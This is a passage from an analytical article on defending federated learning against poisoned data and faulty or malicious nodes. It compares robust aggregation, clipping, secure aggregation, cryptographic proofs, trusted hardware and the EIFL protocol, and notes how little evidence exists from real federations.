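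They considered it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on up to 0.1% of phones, or to take over up to 0.01% completely and send made-up updates. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the plain mean.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of nodes | Made-up updates from 0.01% of nodes |
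|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call the plain mean highly robust on this evidence, although made-up updates lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the datasets. (Elsewhere in the paper, they put the loss on FEMNIST at about two points.) They also score each run by the model's highest accuracy in any round. Their attacker multiplies the update by as much as $10^{20}$, which stops all further learning once the server selects a malicious node. A model ruined this way in round 200 is still scored on its best accuracy through round 199.

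They attribute the robustness to sampling, since most rounds include no malicious phone. How often a round includes one depends on the sample size. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a sample of 50 includes at least one malicious phone in 0.5% of rounds, and a sample of 5,000 does so in 39%.

The case for clipping is stronger. With up to 1% malicious nodes, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point under clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and clipping takes far less computation than the other two. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious nodes, accuracy fell by less than five points under clipping and not at all under the other two rules. Limiting how many examples each node may contribute was also very effective against poisoned data.

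### Small federations

The argument from large numbers doesn't apply to a federation of five hospitals, where one bad hospital is 20% of the nodes and takes part in every round. That share is 2,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for nodes sending made-up updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. To send made-up updates, an attacker would have to break into such an institution and stay there, or the institution itself would have to risk prosecution. They therefore consider such updates impractical in cross-silo federations. They also report that poisoned data, which they assume come from an institution's users, such as a bank's customers, had no effect there even when the server took a plain mean of the updates.

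This reply addresses malice but not faults. A contract doesn't prevent a hospital from accidentally exporting its labels in the wrong order, and such a bug affects all of its records. In a small federation, the operator knows every node and can phone the hospital, but has to see the individual updates to know which one to call.

### What secure aggregation hides

Updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them, so some federations use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the most common method, every pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One node adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If nodes 1 and 2 in the five-node example agree on 7, the first entry of node 1's update changes from 1.0 to 8.0, and node 2's changes from 1.2 to -5.8. The two masked numbers reveal nothing useful by themselves, but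 they add up to 2.2, the same as the original entries. Real masks are much larger and cover every entry.

When all five nodes mask their updates, the server can recover only their sum, (-5.8, -6.1). That sum could come from four good nodes and one bad one, or from five nodes that each sent (-1.16, -1.22). The server can't calculate distances between updates, take a median, compare a node's update with its earlier ones, or give one node a smaller weight.

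Five of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues compare support secure aggregation, counting TensorFlow Federated, which supports it according to its documentation. Chen and colleagues list it for only four, leaving out TensorFlow Federated, and conclude that more than half of the platforms don't use it.

Nodes can still zero or clip their own updates before masking them, and TensorFlow's secure aggregator combines these steps by default. This works for a phone with corrupted data and sound software, but a malicious node can skip the step. The server can also test each new shared model on its own examples and discard the round if accuracy falls. Discarding the round loses every node's work and doesn't identify the node responsible.

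### Proving that an update is short enough

A cryptographic proof can prevent a node from skipping the clipping step:

1. The node sends a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment hides the number but prevents the node from changing it later.
2. The node also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the squares of the committed numbers add up to at most $C^2$, where $C$ is the length limit.
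3. The server excludes any node whose proof fails.
4. The server adds up the masked updates, combines the commitments into a commitment to the sum, and checks that the two match.

A malicious node can then do no more harm than if the server had clipped its update. A backdoor update with a small norm still passes, as it does with ordinary clipping.

Such proofs take a lot of computation because they have to cover every parameter. Han and colleagues proved a different calculation on a server, which took at least half a minute for a single layer, and a phone has much less computing power.

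### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

Some forms of encryption let a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known weights, which is enough to compute a weighted mean. Krum must also multiply encrypted numbers together to compute distances, then compare the results. The median requires comparisons for every parameter, and comparisons are especially slow under encryption.

Two servers can share the work instead. Each node splits its update into two random-looking parts, for example 1.0 into 8.3 and -7.3, and sends one part to each server. The servers then calculate the distances together without either seeing an update. This protects the nodes only if the servers don't combine their information.

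Estimates of the extra computation that encryption requires differ widely. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) combines reputation scores with encrypted addition for industrial sensors and reports only 18% more computation than without encryption. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the computation required by this kind of encryption as prohibitive for large-scale use. The size of the model probably accounts for part of the difference.

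Special hardware avoids most of these calculations. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Nodes send it encrypted updates, and the program inside decrypts them, applies any aggregation rule and releases only the result. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (2025) runs Krum, the trimmed mean and the median this way. NVIDIA's security overview describes running the FLARE server in such an environment. The nodes then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and need a way to verify which program is running.

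### Comparing group sums

The server can also divide the nodes into groups and use secure aggregation within each group. It receives one average per group and can compare these averages or take their median. This resembles bucketing, but the groups here are meant to hide individual updates.

Larger groups hide each node better but, as with bucketing, a few bad nodes can then corrupt a larger share of the group averages. If 10 of 100 nodes are bad, the median of the group averages usually fails with groups of ten, because about 7 of the 10 groups contain a bad node.

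To find a single bad node, the server can regroup the nodes each round and look for the one that is always in a suspicious group. With 100 nodes in groups of ten, fewer than one honest node on average shares a group with the bad node two rounds in a row. But regrouping gradually undoes the privacy that comes from showing the server only group sums. If the updates stayed the same from round to round, the server could eventually calculate each one from the different sums. Real updates change, but the server could still estimate them.

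In a federation of five hospitals, grouping hardly works. If nodes 1 to 3 form one group and nodes 4 and 5 the other, the group averages are (1.03, 0.97) and (-4.45, -4.50). With only two groups there is no majority, and even if the server flags the second group, it can't determine whether node 4 or node 5 is at fault. Node 4 could also compute node 5's update by subtracting its own from the group's sum.

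### EIFL: checking the server instead of the nodes

Liao and colleagues' method, EIFL, is a recent example of what secure aggregation costs. It protects nodes against a dishonest server, which might return a false sum or misuse the finished model:

1. The nodes send masked models, and the server returns their sum, which is still masked.
2. Each node derives the same random vector $V$ from the masked sum.
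3. Each node multiplies its own model $g_k$ by $V$, entry by entry, adds up the products to get the single number $V\cdot g_k$, and sends that number in masked form.
4. The nodes exchange the information they need to remove the masks, in encrypted form so that the server can't use it.
5. Each node removes the masks, which gives it the sum of the models, $g$, and the sum of the single numbers. It accepts the result only if

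$$V\cdot g=\sum_k V\cdot g_k$$

If the server has altered the sum, the two sides almost certainly differ. The check doesn't detect bad nodes, because a node passes if it sends a poisoned model with the matching number. Liao and colleagues assume that all nodes follow the protocol, and they leave malicious nodes to other methods.

EIFL leaves the operator with even less to inspect than ordinary secure aggregation does. The server never sees the unmasked sum, so it can't test the new shared model on its own examples, and only the nodes can test it.

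The table shows the resources used per round for a model with 100,000 parameters. The times are sums over the steps that Liao and colleagues list for one node.

| Nodes | Computing time per node | Data per node | Data at the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 s | 606 KB | 12 MB |
| 100 | 8.8 s | 945 KB | 92 MB |

With 100 nodes, EIFL's own additions take only about 0.13 of the 8.8 seconds, and creating and removing the masks takes nearly all the rest. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the model's size, a network with 1.2 million parameters, like the one in Liao and colleagues' accuracy tests, would take about 100 seconds per round. These times come from a single-threaded Python prototype on a workstation, so better code would shorten them and running it on a phone would lengthen them. Rounding the models to 16 bits lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1%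 to 97.4% on handwritten digits.

### Evidence from real nodes

Despite their paper's title, Chen and colleagues measured simulated federations, as did Shejwalkar and colleagues. Neither paper reports a case of a hospital or company discovering bad data or faulty software at a real node. Ma and colleagues studied real machine failures, but in a data centre. In the tooth X-ray study, the researchers corrupted the labels on purpose.

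Platform documentation suggests what operators could notice. FLIP, a healthcare platform from the London AI Centre, runs Flower's federated averaging and sends the status, metrics and errors of each job to a central hub. Its operators would see a crash, but a hospital with wrong labels would finish training without an error, so they could detect the problem only from its metrics. Clara Train, NVIDIA's earlier medical platform, took its averaging rule from a real federation that classified breast density, and it let operators change a hospital's weight by hand. These features would let operators notice a bad node and reduce its influence, but they don't show that anyone has done so.

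The lack of documented cases in this evidence doesn't show whether faults in real nodes are rare or common. A hospital may correct its labels without publishing anything, or keep quiet to protect its reputation. Under secure aggregation, the operator may never learn that a node was at fault. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may not know that it could have reached 85%. The false positive and false negative rates of any check in actual use are also unknown.

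A useful case report would include how many nodes the check flagged, what inspectors found in those nodes' data and software, and whether the model improved after the repair. Inspectors would also need to examine some nodes that passed the check, to estimate how many faulty ones it had missed. One small federation would have too few nodes for a precise estimate. If inspectors examined 20 typical hospitals and found no faults, up to 14% of all such hospitals could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.
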